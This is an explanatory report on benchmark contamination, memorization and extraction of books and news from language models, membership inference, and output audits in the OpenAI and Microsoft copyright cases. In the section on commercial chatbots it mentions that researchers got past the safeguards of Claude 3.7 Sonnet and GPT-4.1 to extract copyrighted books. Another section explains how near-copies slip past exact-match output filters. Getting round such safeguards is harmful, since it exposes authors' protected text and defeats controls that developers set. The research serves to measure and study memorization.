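Ranking 47 public models by the paraphrased items gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the originals (correlation 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination raises scores without much changing the ranking. This holds only for contamination that the method can detect. If all the models had learned the same items equally well, it would detect nothing. The models were also of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generation, which is now well out of date.

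Changing the numbers as well as the words is a stronger test, because the memorized answer is then usually wrong. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2026) automates this. From each problem, a language model writes a template with blanks, a generator that fills them with suitable values, and a program that calculates the answer. "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob" becomes a family of problems in which someone has n apples and gives away k, and the program returns n − k. Each program must also reproduce the known answer to the original problem.

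They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on four benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Original problems | Fresh versions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easy, widely circulated) | 94.9 | 95.2 | +0.4 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, less circulated) | 58.3 | 57.3 | −1.0 |
| AIME 2025 (hard, widely circulated) | 79.2 | 72.1 | −7.1 |
| AIME 2024 (hard, in circulation longer) | 84.5 | 70.3 | −14.2 |

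All 16 models did worse on the fresh versions of both AIME contests. Familiarity with the original problems is the best explanation on this evidence. In some cases the model carried over a feature of the original solution, such as a square grid, to a version where the grid was no longer square. Scores on Beyond-AIME hardly changed after the same procedure, which suggests that the new numbers didn't cause the drop by making the problems harder, as they might when the original numbers work out neatly, which is often the case in contest problems. The edits to the two AIME contests were about equally large, and the drop for 2024 was also about twice the drop for 2025 when two other language models wrote the templates.

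The margins of error that Cheng and colleagues report reflect how much the drop varied among the models, but not the uncertainty from having only 30 problems in each contest. A different 30 might have given a different average. The method also cannot show where the familiarity came from.

The rankings changed more here than in Xiao and Cheng's results. GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place on the original AIME 2024 problems to twelfth on the fresh ones, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points, twice the average loss. So a leaderboard can mislead readers about which model is better, at least on a short and famous test.

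### The order of the questions

The check with the strongest statistical basis ignores whether the model gets the answers right. Benchmarks circulate as files in which the items have a fixed but arbitrary order. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, reasoned that a model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer this order to any other. The test joins the items into one long text, asks the model how probable it is, and repeats this with the items shuffled m times. The p-value is then

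p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the original) / (m + 1)

If the original order scores higher than all 99 shuffles, p is 1/100. An uncontaminated model would produce a result that extreme only once in a hundred tries. To get smaller p-values without millions of shuffles, Oren and colleagues split the file into sections, compare the original order with the average shuffle in each, and test whether the average difference is above zero.

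Researchers checked a method for detecting contamination by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on data that contained ten test sets, repeated between 1 and 100 times. The method reliably detected test sets that appeared at least ten times and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. The researchers then applied it to four public models and found little evidence of contamination.

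In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) applied this test to models that answer questions about medical images. On a public copy of the benchmark OmniMedVQA, five models assigned a higher probability to the published order than to most shuffled orders. For three of them, the published order was more probable than any of 10,000 shuffles. BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no known training on medical questions, showed no such difference. The public copy contains only the benchmark's training portion, so the result shows that the models were exposed to the file, but not necessarily that their developers made a mistake.

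On another benchmark, PathVQA, one of the medical study's models also preferred the published order (p = 0.002), but so did BLIP-2. This is probably because PathVQA lists questions about the same slide together, so the original order reads more naturally even to a model that has never seen it. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the order is arbitrary, and for many published files nobody knows whether it is. Running the test on a model that cannot have seen the benchmark is an easy safeguard.

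A negative result proves much less. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) applied the test to AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests used to check whether models refuse, and found no significant preference in eight small models. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the test detects a dataset only if it entered the training data as a file, and misses items that entered one at a time, in another format or as paraphrases. The eight models may have seen many of the requests on web pages that each quoted a few.

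None of these behavioural checks would detect the shallow generalization that the Olmo 3 study describes. In the MuSR experiment, the model did as well on the unseen half of the mysteries as on the seen half, so comparing old and new items would not have revealed a problem. Changing the numbers in a question would not help either, because a model that has learned the algorithm can apply it to any numbers. Testing whether the model remembers the order of items in a file would also find nothing if the model never saw the file.

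Adding a second benchmark that tests the same ability in a different form gives a better chance of measuring real ability. If a model improves on one set of mystery puzzles but not on another that it can already partly solve, it has probably learned the format of the first set. The Olmo 3 study recommends that developers report a second benchmark of this kind as a control next to each benchmark, and that they choose one on which the model scores well above chance.

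## Does matching text show what a model has memorized?

Benchmark contamination concerns whether a model has seen certain text, but for novels, news articles and private documents, people often also want to know whether the model can reproduce the text. A language model stores numerical weights, not files, but training sometimes encodes a passage in the weights so precisely that a user can recover it. Researchers call the encoding memorization and the recovery extraction. They usually test for both by comparing a model's output with the original text.

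### Completing a known passage

The standard test uses 100 tokens of text from the training data. The tester gives the model the first 50, called the prefix, and has it continue by choosing the most probable token at each step. If the continuation is identical to the other 50 tokens, the passage counts as extracted.

This test misses passages that a model would often reproduce in normal use. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. When the model always chose the most probable token, its continuation differed slightly from Fitzgerald's text, so the test missed the passage. But when the model drew tokens at random, as models normally do, it had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text.

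Nobody has to sample thousands of continuations to find this chance. The tester runs the model once over the true text and multiplies the probabilities that it gives to the 50 tokens t₁ to t₅₀:

p = P(t₁ | prefix) × P(t₂ | prefix, t₁) × … × P(t₅₀ | prefix, t₁, …, t₄₉)

The product shrinks quickly. Even if every token has a probability of 90%, p is only about 0.5%, so the model has almost certainly memorized a passage with a p of several percent. The probability also separates passages that get the same result on a yes-or-no test. On average, a user gets the text once in two tries if p is 50%, and once in a thousand if it is 0.1%.

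Requiring an exact match is still too strict. In the *Gatsby* example, the continuation that failed the test had a probability of 14.8%, and a third version, also near-verbatim, had 6.7%. Together with the exact match, they give at least a 35.8% chance of a near-verbatim copy. Ideally the tester would add up the probabilities of all such versions, but more than a trillion sequences differ from a 50-token passage in at most two tokens. Estimating the total by random sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage.

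Cooper and colleagues instead follow the 20 or so most probable partial continuations at each step, and add up the probabilities of those that end close to the original. The sum is a lower bound on the true probability, and finding it takes roughly as much computation as generating 20 samples. On Wikipedia text, this method raised the share of passages that count as extractable from 1.42% to 2.57% for OLMo 2 32B, a model from the Allen Institute. In some cases, the probability was zero for an exact copy but over 85% for a near-verbatim one.

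### Two hundred books

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 14 downloadable models had memorized from 200 books, using the probability that a model would continue a passage exactly as the book does. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. Half were chosen at random, and the rest included popular and obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

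From each book, the researchers took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A passage counted as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. They then calculated the book's coverage:

coverage = (characters that lie in the second half of at least one extracted passage) / (characters in the book)

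The table shows percent coverage for two books at three stricter thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. All three models had trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | p ≥ 1% | p ≥ 10% | p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9 | 75.4 | 43.3 |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
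| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An average over many books doesn't show how much memorization varies from book to book. Llama 3.1 70B could complete only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, and its coverage of most of the 200 books was below 2%, but it had memorized practically all of Orwell's *1984*. Models of similar size also differed on the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B.

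Low coverage can also mean that the prefix was too short. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. For other books, coverage stayed incomplete however long the prefix was.

To check for false alarms, Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage reached the threshold. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the probabilities of all other passages were at least a trillion times too low. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could complete text in only four small areas of the book, including a quotation from the King James Bible and one from a speech by Barack Obama. The model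 had presumably learned these quotations elsewhere.

A model that can complete separate passages of a book may still be unable to produce the whole book in one go, since each test gives it a new piece of the original. Llama 3.1 70B could do both for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Starting from the first few words, it generated a copy of the book that scored 0.992 on a word-by-word comparison, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting.

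### Whole books from commercial chatbots

Companies that sell access to a chatbot usually don't show users its token probabilities, so outsiders have to work with the text it returns. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model only a short passage from a book's opening and compared everything it then wrote with the original.

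A single long output may contain faithful passages, small slips and invented scenes, so they needed a score that credits only the first:

1. A program finds runs of words that occur in both texts in the same order.
2. It joins neighbouring runs separated by no more than two words, and discards any result shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins what is left across gaps of up to ten words, and discards everything shorter than 100 words.
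4. It adds up the matching words, leaving out those in the gaps, and divides by the length of the book.

In near-verbatim recall, two matching runs of 70 and 45 words with one changed word between them would add 115 words to the total, but an isolated run of 90 words would add nothing. The result tends to be too low because it excludes isolated runs like this one and passages that the model reproduced out of order.

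Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of each of four books: *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The first two are still under copyright in the United States. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter*.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest near-verbatim passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
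| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

These figures can't be used to rank the models. The researchers had to get past the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not those of the other two. They also used different settings for each model and mostly reported the best run. Most attempts recovered 10% of the book or less, even though the researchers chose most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them. Newer models have since replaced all four, and we can't tell from this study how the newer ones would do.

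The companies had not published their training data, so Ahmed and colleagues had to infer that the books were in it. The inference is strong for passages this long, because a model is very unlikely to produce thousands of consecutive words of a novel by chance. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, and no model could continue even its opening.

The score is also a poor measure of other kinds of borrowing. GPT-4.1 wrote a continuation of *A Game of Thrones* with the same characters and a very similar opening scene, but its recall was zero because none of the matching passages was long enough to count.

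### Near-copies that pass an exact filter

An obvious way to stop a model from outputting memorized text is to block any output that matches its training data. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built such a filter to test whether it would be enough. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete an n-gram from the training set. If so, the model has to choose another.

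The filter stores the n-grams in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored entry but occasionally reports one that isn't there. Ippolito and colleagues kept only n-grams that occur more than once, since models are most likely to memorize repeated text. For the 800 gigabytes of the Pile, the table was 1.6 gigabytes, so it would be practical for a company to check every token.

The filter blocked exact copies, as designed, but the models still produced memorized text. Instead of an exact copy, they often produced one with small differences in spelling, punctuation or wording that a reader would hardly notice. In 2022, GitHub's filter for Copilot also let through well-known public code with superficial changes.

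Even without a filter, counting only exact matches underestimated memorization. When Ippolito and colleagues also counted continuations that shared most of their short n-grams with the original, they found up to twice as many memorized passages. They warned that their threshold was rough and might include text that a human judge would not call a copy and miss text that a judge would. A filter with a looser match rule would have the same problem and block some text that was not copied.

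Developers can instead try to prevent memorization during training. Removing duplicate documents helps, but a model may still memorize a document that occurs only once. Differentially private training mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any single example can affect the model, but in 2022 it made models noticeably worse, and no leading model used it.

### Completing text that developers have removed

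The opposite error is to conclude from a successful completion that the text was in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by training models twice. They defined a text as a member of the training data if it shares at least one n-gram with any document there. With n equal to the length of the text, only exact copies count. The experiment had four steps:

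1. They trained a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text.
2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded each case in which it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did this for 151,598 documents.
3. They deleted every 50-token stretch of the training data that shared an n-gram with any of the recorded texts.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and repeated the test.

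New models trained without exact copies of the texts still completed up to 40% of them. This fell to about 1% when the training data also excluded every stretch that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the texts.

For a few of these leftover texts, Liu and colleagues searched the original training data and found near-duplicates in every case. If a filter deletes only exact copies of a 50-token passage, a web page that quotes the passage with one comma missing stays in the data. So do two pages that quote tokens 1 to 35 and tokens 25 to 50, respectively. To continue the passage, a model only has to learn which token follows the ones before it, and the two fragments together contain every step. A filter that removes any page sharing 20 consecutive tokens with the passage would catch all three pages, but it would still miss shorter quotations.

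The texts that the models could still complete after the strictest filtering were mostly predictable sequences, such as lists that count upward in Roman numerals. A model can continue these without having seen them, because the pattern determines what comes next. Liu and colleagues found no case of a model producing original prose by itself, at least among models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

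In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues built training sets that shared no n-gram with a chosen new text, such as a recent news article. Models fine-tuned on these sets could often complete the text, and larger models generally did so more easily. They recommend that developers publish other measures alongside n-gram overlap, and that membership tests treat a group of similar texts as one unit.

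These results weaken several common claims about training data. A developer who deletes a document from the training data and finds none of its n-grams left still cannot promise that the model won't reproduce it. If a model outputs a paragraph from an author's book word for word, the author can be fairly sure that the model learned it somewhere, unless the paragraph is very predictable. But the model may have learned it from a review or a quotation site rather than from the book.

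There is much less doubt when a model reproduces an entire novel, because quotations would have to cover nearly all of the book to explain the match. The training data almost certainly included the book or something very close to it, though perhaps not the particular file an accuser has in mind. This doesn't settle whether the model contains a copy in the legal sense. A failed completion test is weak evidence that a book was not in the training data. *Sandman Slim* was in the training data of all three models in the table above, yet a completion test recovers almost none of it.

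### Judging membership from a model's behaviour

Membership inference is meant for texts like *Sandman Slim*, which a model may have been trained on without being able to reproduce. The tester calculates a score for a text from the model's behaviour and, if the score is high enough, concludes that the text was a "member" of the training data. Most methods start with the probability the model assigns to the text. One of the oldest, Zlib, divides the text's log-perplexity by its compressed size, because repetitive text is easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on it.

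These methods need token probabilities. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, proposed a method that needs only the model's text output:

1. Give the model the first half of the text and sample 50 to 100 continuations.
2. For each continuation, calculate the share of words in the true second half that belong to a run of at least L words also found in the continuation.
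3. Combine the shares into one score, for instance by taking the highest, and compare it with a threshold.

If the true second half has 200 words and a model's continuation shares two separate runs with it, of 8 and 12 words, the coverage is 10%. An extraction test would count this as a failure, but the overlap may be higher than a model's output usually has with text the model has never seen.

The table shows the AUROC (0.5 is chance) on four test sets. The members are texts that probably predate the models' training, and the sets differ mainly in where the non-members come from.

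| Test set | Non-members | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 1 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookMIA | Newer books | 0.84 | – | – | – |
| WikiMIA | Newer Wikipedia articles | 0.64 | – | – | 0.65 |
| WikiMIA-24 | Wikipedia articles from after March 2024 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| WikiMIA 2024 Hard | Newer versions of the same articles | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the method seems to work well only when the members and non-members are about different subjects. An article about a 2024 event is hard for any model trained earlier to continue, so a low score may mean only that the model lacks the facts. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the older test sets and created the hard set to reduce it. That set may be too hard, though, because a model that has memorized the old version of an article will often do well on the new version too. On Llama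 1 65B, the method held steady at 0.64 while the simplest probability-based test fell from 0.74 on WikiMIA-24 to 0.57 on the hard set, so the method does seem to detect some real memorization.

### The search for fair non-members

To measure the accuracy of any such method, researchers need texts that the model has not seen but that otherwise resemble those it has. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* why such texts are hard to find. In WikiMIA, the articles the model had seen and those it hadn't use different words. A simple classifier that looks only at the words, without using the language model, identified 94.7% of the articles the model had seen, with a 5% false positive rate. This was far better than the best membership method proposed on that test set.

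Setting aside a random part of the data before training doesn't fully solve the problem, because web corpora are full of duplicates and some of the reserved texts also occur in the training part. Removing these texts from the reserved part creates a new difference between the two parts. Suppose a rare document has two copies. If both land in the reserved part, both stay, because the clean-up only compares reserved texts with training texts. If both land in the training part and the developers remove duplicates there, only one stays. On some collections prepared this way, a classifier that didn't use the model at all distinguished reserved texts from training texts with an AUROC of 0.86.

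Wang and colleagues avoid this by using a copy of the model saved partway through training. Because developers shuffle the data beforehand, the texts the model has already processed are similar to those still to come. For the Pythia models, classifiers that looked only at the words scored between 0.49 and 0.51 at telling the two groups apart, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Six published methods for detecting training texts scored in the same range on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Another method, which takes much more computation because it requires training many comparison models, has succeeded on pretraining data, but Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to test it.

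In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods on larger models and more kinds of data. They used OLMo 2, whose entire training data is public, and matched texts from that data (members) with texts outside it (non-members) by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. They excluded any non-member with 20% or more of its 13-grams in the training data. The best methods, including Zlib, one of the simplest, reached an average AUROC of 0.68. This means that even the best methods rank a random non-member above a random member about a third of the time.

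Replacing the matched members with randomly chosen ones changed the scores by up to 0.42. On a collection of mathematical web pages, plain perplexity's score rose by 0.29 and Zlib's fell by 0.31. An accuracy figure from a badly matched test set can therefore be too high or too low.

A 13-gram rule misses paraphrases, so the model may in effect have seen some of the non-members, which would make the methods look worse than they are. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested the n-gram coverage method, so its accuracy on their better-matched texts is unknown. For now, if an extraction test does not recover text from an author's book, the author has no other reliable test to use.

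Membership inference works much better on problems and solutions from purpose-built mathematics collections than on other text. On OLMo 2, the more effective methods averaged 0.86 for these collections and 0.59 for everything else. On GSM8K, Zlib reached 0.99 with the 32-billion-parameter model. Ordinary mathematical web pages and forum posts were no easier to detect than other text, and the number of copies in the training data did not explain the difference. The newer Olmo 3 models showed the same pattern on GSM8K, so these methods may be more useful for finding leaked mathematics problems than for finding novels.

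## Can a count of copied words settle a copyright claim?

An output can infringe copyright without repeating a sentence, and a model's memorizing a book doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has infringed. The largest American dispute over AI and copyright involves both possibilities. Authors and news publishers began suing OpenAI in 2023, and later its partner Microsoft, for using their work to train the models behind ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that a dozen such cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in New York in April 2025. Experts for both sides then ran lookup audits on millions of stored conversations. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. OpenAI and Microsoft based part of their argument on how little copied text the experts had found.

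### Copies in the chat logs

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the publishers' cases, reports that its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions of the publishers' articles in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. A separate 2026 brief with the same title, which OpenAI filed in the authors' cases, reports 14 verbatim or near-verbatim copies from 212 books in the same conversations. The authors' side searched 108 million conversations and found 31.

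Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) relies on a search of 8.2 million Copilot conversations by the authors' own expert, Shawn Shan, who found 24 responses with 30 words that matched one of the books. In the news cases, Microsoft says the publishers' expert found 59,545 logs with at least 16 words in common with news content used for grounding, according to Abu-Fadel's *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (2026). Grounding means that the system fetches web pages and bases its answer on them.

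| Product and material | Who searched | Conversations | What counted | Found | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, news | OpenAI's expert | 20 million | Verbatim text | 24 | 1.2 |
| ChatGPT, books | OpenAI's expert | 20 million | Verbatim or near-verbatim text | 14 | 0.7 |
| ChatGPT, books | Authors' side | 108 million | Copied text | 31 | 0.3 |
| Copilot, books | Authors' expert | 8.2 million | 30 matching words | 24 | 2.9 |
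| Copilot, news | Publishers' expert | 8.2 million | 16 words shared with grounding content | 59,545 | 7,262 |

All of these figures come from the defendants' briefs, even those their opponents' experts produced, so the defendants chose which ones to present. The evidence doesn't support comparing the figures in the last column. For instance, they don't show that Copilot copies books four times as often as ChatGPT.

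### Thresholds, web pages and denominators

A passage of 25 matching words would count under a 16-word rule but not under a 30-word rule. The longest verbatim news passages OpenAI mentions had 29 and 43 words, and the 29-word passage would fall just short of the threshold in Shan's Copilot search. Twelve of the 14 copies from books had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122.

OpenAI adds that none of the 14 copies exceeded 0.017% of a book. A book would have to be over 700,000 words long, more than twice the length of *A Game of Thrones*, for 122 words to make up only 0.017% of it, so at least one of these figures looks wrong.

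The 59,545 Copilot logs measure overlap with articles the system had just fetched. Because the system already had the text, an overlap shows nothing about what the model memorized in training. News articles also contain many quotations, and a match rule would count sixteen words spoken by a senator even though the newspaper does not own them.

The publishers use a stricter rule to identify their articles in the defendants' training data. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the New York Times and the Daily News group seek judgment without trial only for articles where at least 80% of the three-word runs appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. The publishers remove quoted material before comparing the texts.

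Changing one word breaks three of these three-word runs. A 1,000-word article has 998 runs, so a copy could have about 66 scattered word changes and still meet the first condition. A lightly edited copy can therefore meet the rule, but only if it keeps most of the article. The 16-word condition alone would be much easier to meet. Abu-Fadel does not say whether the publishers' expert removed quotations from the Copilot logs too, or whether the 16 words had to be consecutive.

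The count also depends on how the parties chose the conversations. Microsoft says the 8.2 million Copilot logs were selected because they mentioned the publishers' websites, which should make copied news more likely to turn up. This strengthens Microsoft's argument about news but not about books. Someone who mentions a newspaper's website is probably no more likely than other users to ask for a chapter of a novel, so the sample may contain few conversations that called for quoting one.

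The same result can also look small or large depending on the denominator. Shan's 24 responses amount to 0.00029% of conversations, which shows how seldom the users in this sample received such text. But they came from 10 of the 212 books, or nearly 5%, which is closer to what an author would want to know. Even a very low rate can produce many copies in a popular product. At the rate OpenAI's expert found for news, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 verbatim reproductions.

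Even the rates that OpenAI lists together have different denominators. OpenAI attributes a rate of 0.000002% to the expert for The Intercept, one of the publishers. A single match in 20 million conversations would be 0.000005%, so this rate must come from a larger collection.

### The dispute over the ChatGPT sample

The 20 million ChatGPT conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, they exclude temporary chats, deleted chats and the logs of business customers. If a user obtained an article and then deleted the conversation, that conversation would not be in the sample.

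The publishers say the sample is also skewed. In a motion for sanctions, they accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the first lawsuit, some of them in breach of a court order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They had asked for 120 million conversations but accepted 20 million as a first step after OpenAI described larger searches as difficult and costly. OpenAI then replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers argue that these changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages, the kind most likely to contain their articles.

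The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that complete logs would have shown substantial copying. OpenAI replied in August 2026 that the publishers had mischaracterized events and were complaining about routine practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). According to PPC Land, the publishers' September motion pursues claims over outputs only against Microsoft, because they consider it premature to raise the issue against OpenAI until the court rules on sanctions.

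The replacements alone are unlikely to have hidden widespread copying of the kind OpenAI's expert counted. If they affected a tenth of the sample, and the missing conversations had contained copied news ten times as often as the rest, the overall rate would be about 2.3 per million instead of 1.2. The deletions before sampling are harder to assess, since nobody can now search those conversations.

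The logs also reflect OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and checks outputs against a Bloom filter, the compact lookup table described earlier. Checking against all the training data would be infeasible, so the filter holds only a subset, chosen from sequences that internal tests found likely to be repeated. A filter for exact text can miss near-copies, and a search of the logs for verbatim text would miss them too.

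The plaintiffs obtained logs from before OpenAI introduced the filter, to see what happened without it. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million of these logs. Added to the original 20 million, they would make up the 108 million in which the authors found 31 copies. If so, the older logs contained no more copying than the newer ones, perhaps because few people had asked for it. But different people did the counting, so the comparison is weak evidence about the filter.

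### Prompting a model for copies

The conversation logs show only what users received, so the experts also prompted the models directly to find out what they could produce. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. This result doesn't rule out copying at the rate of 1.2 per million that the same expert found in the logs. When something fails to happen in n independent tries, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 68,000 tries, that is about 44 per million.

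Deliberate attempts to extract text recovered more. In a second study, OpenAI's expert used over 9,400 prompts to try to extract 19 articles and recovered 2.3% of their content on average. Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and the publisher Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, along with models and settings that ordinary users don't have. OpenAI says they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of these publishers' articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each of these partly recovered articles.

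Here too, a small percentage can be a large number of articles. The Times alone asserts rights in 6,030,928 articles, and 2.6% of these would be about 157,000. An average of 4.4% doesn't show whether the models reproduced a sentence or two of every article or most of a few articles. In the earlier study of 200 books, one model had memorized almost nothing from most of the books but practically all of *1984*.

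For the books, Shan made about 5.3 million attempts, and fewer than 1% produced a 30-word match. The longest continuous passage was 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI describes this as only 0.62% of the novel, but it is six or seven pages long.

Microsoft objects that Shan already had the books and fed the models long passages from them. This is a good argument about lost sales, since someone who must own a novel to extract part of it is unlikely to use the chatbot as a substitute. It is a weaker argument about memorization, because the model still had to supply the 1,899 words that followed the prompt.

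### When similarity becomes infringement

To win a claim of direct infringement in the United States, a plaintiff must own a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied original elements of the work, as Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out. If the alleged copy is a chatbot's answer, the court compares it with the work to decide whether the two are substantially similar, meaning that the answer takes enough protected expression from the work. Anyone may use facts, ideas and stock scenes, so similarities in these don't count.

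In a copyright case, similarity can be used to show that the defendant copied and, separately, that the defendant copied too much. A long run of shared words is excellent evidence of copying, but whether the defendant copied too much depends on what the words are and what else was taken.

No word count would predict how American courts have ruled in some copyright cases. In *Williams v. Crichton* (1996), a writer of children's stories about a dinosaur park sued over *Jurassic Park* and lost, because the works mostly shared the idea of such a park and the features that naturally go with it. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), the publisher of a quiz book about the television comedy *Seinfeld* lost, although few of the 643 questions quoted dialogue. The show's writers had invented the events the book asked about, and the court treated those events as expression. In *Harper & Row v.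 Nation Enterprises* (1985), a magazine had quoted about 300 words from former President Ford's unpublished memoirs. The Supreme Court rejected its defence, partly because the magazine had taken the heart of the book.

A count of copied words can therefore overstate the number of infringements if it includes text with little or no protection. OpenAI points out that the publishers' works include sports results from 1941 and a list of snow totals in Colorado. The count can also be too low, since it would miss a chatbot's retelling of a protected story in new words. OpenAI itself notes that deciding whether any particular output is substantially similar to an article would need a separate analysis. So the number of infringements could be lower or higher than the 24 reproductions.

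Judge Learned Hand explained in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930) why a fixed threshold is unlikely to solve this problem. A play can be described at many levels, from its full dialogue to a bare statement of its subject. At some level the description becomes general enough that anyone may use it, but Hand wrote that "nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can."

### Summaries of novels and of news

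Judge Stein has considered summaries of both kinds of work. In the New York Times case in 2025, he wrote that works are not substantially similar if they share only "general or underlying facts and ideas". OpenAI quotes this passage and says he had already rejected the publishers' claim that its models infringe by summarizing the facts in their articles.

Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) describes a claim by book authors that ChatGPT could write accurate summaries of their books and outlines for possible sequels. OpenAI relied on the news ruling, arguing that these outputs were like the news summaries. It also argued that the complaint included no examples for the court to compare. On 27 October 2025, Stein let the claim proceed. He relied on two ChatGPT outputs about George R.R. Martin's novels, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims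 ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025).

The two rulings can be reconciled. A news story reports real events, which nobody owns, so a summary that describes them in different words may contain little that belongs to the newspaper. A novelist also invents the events and the people, so a detailed retelling can take protected expression even if it shares no sentence with the book. The quiz book about *Seinfeld* lost for the same reason.

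The October ruling does not mean that every book summary infringes. On a motion to dismiss, a judge takes the plaintiffs' factual claims as true and asks only whether they could support a case. A sentence about a novel's premise takes much less from the book than a scene-by-scene account, and even a substantially similar summary may qualify as fair use, the American defence for certain unlicensed uses. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT's summaries are no different from those available free online and have not hurt the market for the books.

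The audits can't resolve this point, because a search for 30 matching words would normally miss a summary. If the authors are right about summaries, the table leaves out much of the copying that matters to them.

### Is the model itself a copy?

Some of the plaintiffs' claims don't depend on outputs. Class Plaintiffs argue that OpenAI infringed their copyrights when it downloaded their books from a pirate library and again when it copied them for training. Under these claims, OpenAI could have infringed even if its chatbot never quoted a book. They also argue that training encodes protected elements, such as word choice and characters, in the model.

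The main defence is fair use. The audits are mainly relevant to two of the four factors courts weigh, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. OpenAI argues that its product is no substitute for the plaintiffs' text because it almost never displays that text. It also cites the Google Books case, where the court found fair use even though the plaintiffs' experts had extracted 16% of a book, compared with an average of 4.4% for the articles in this case.

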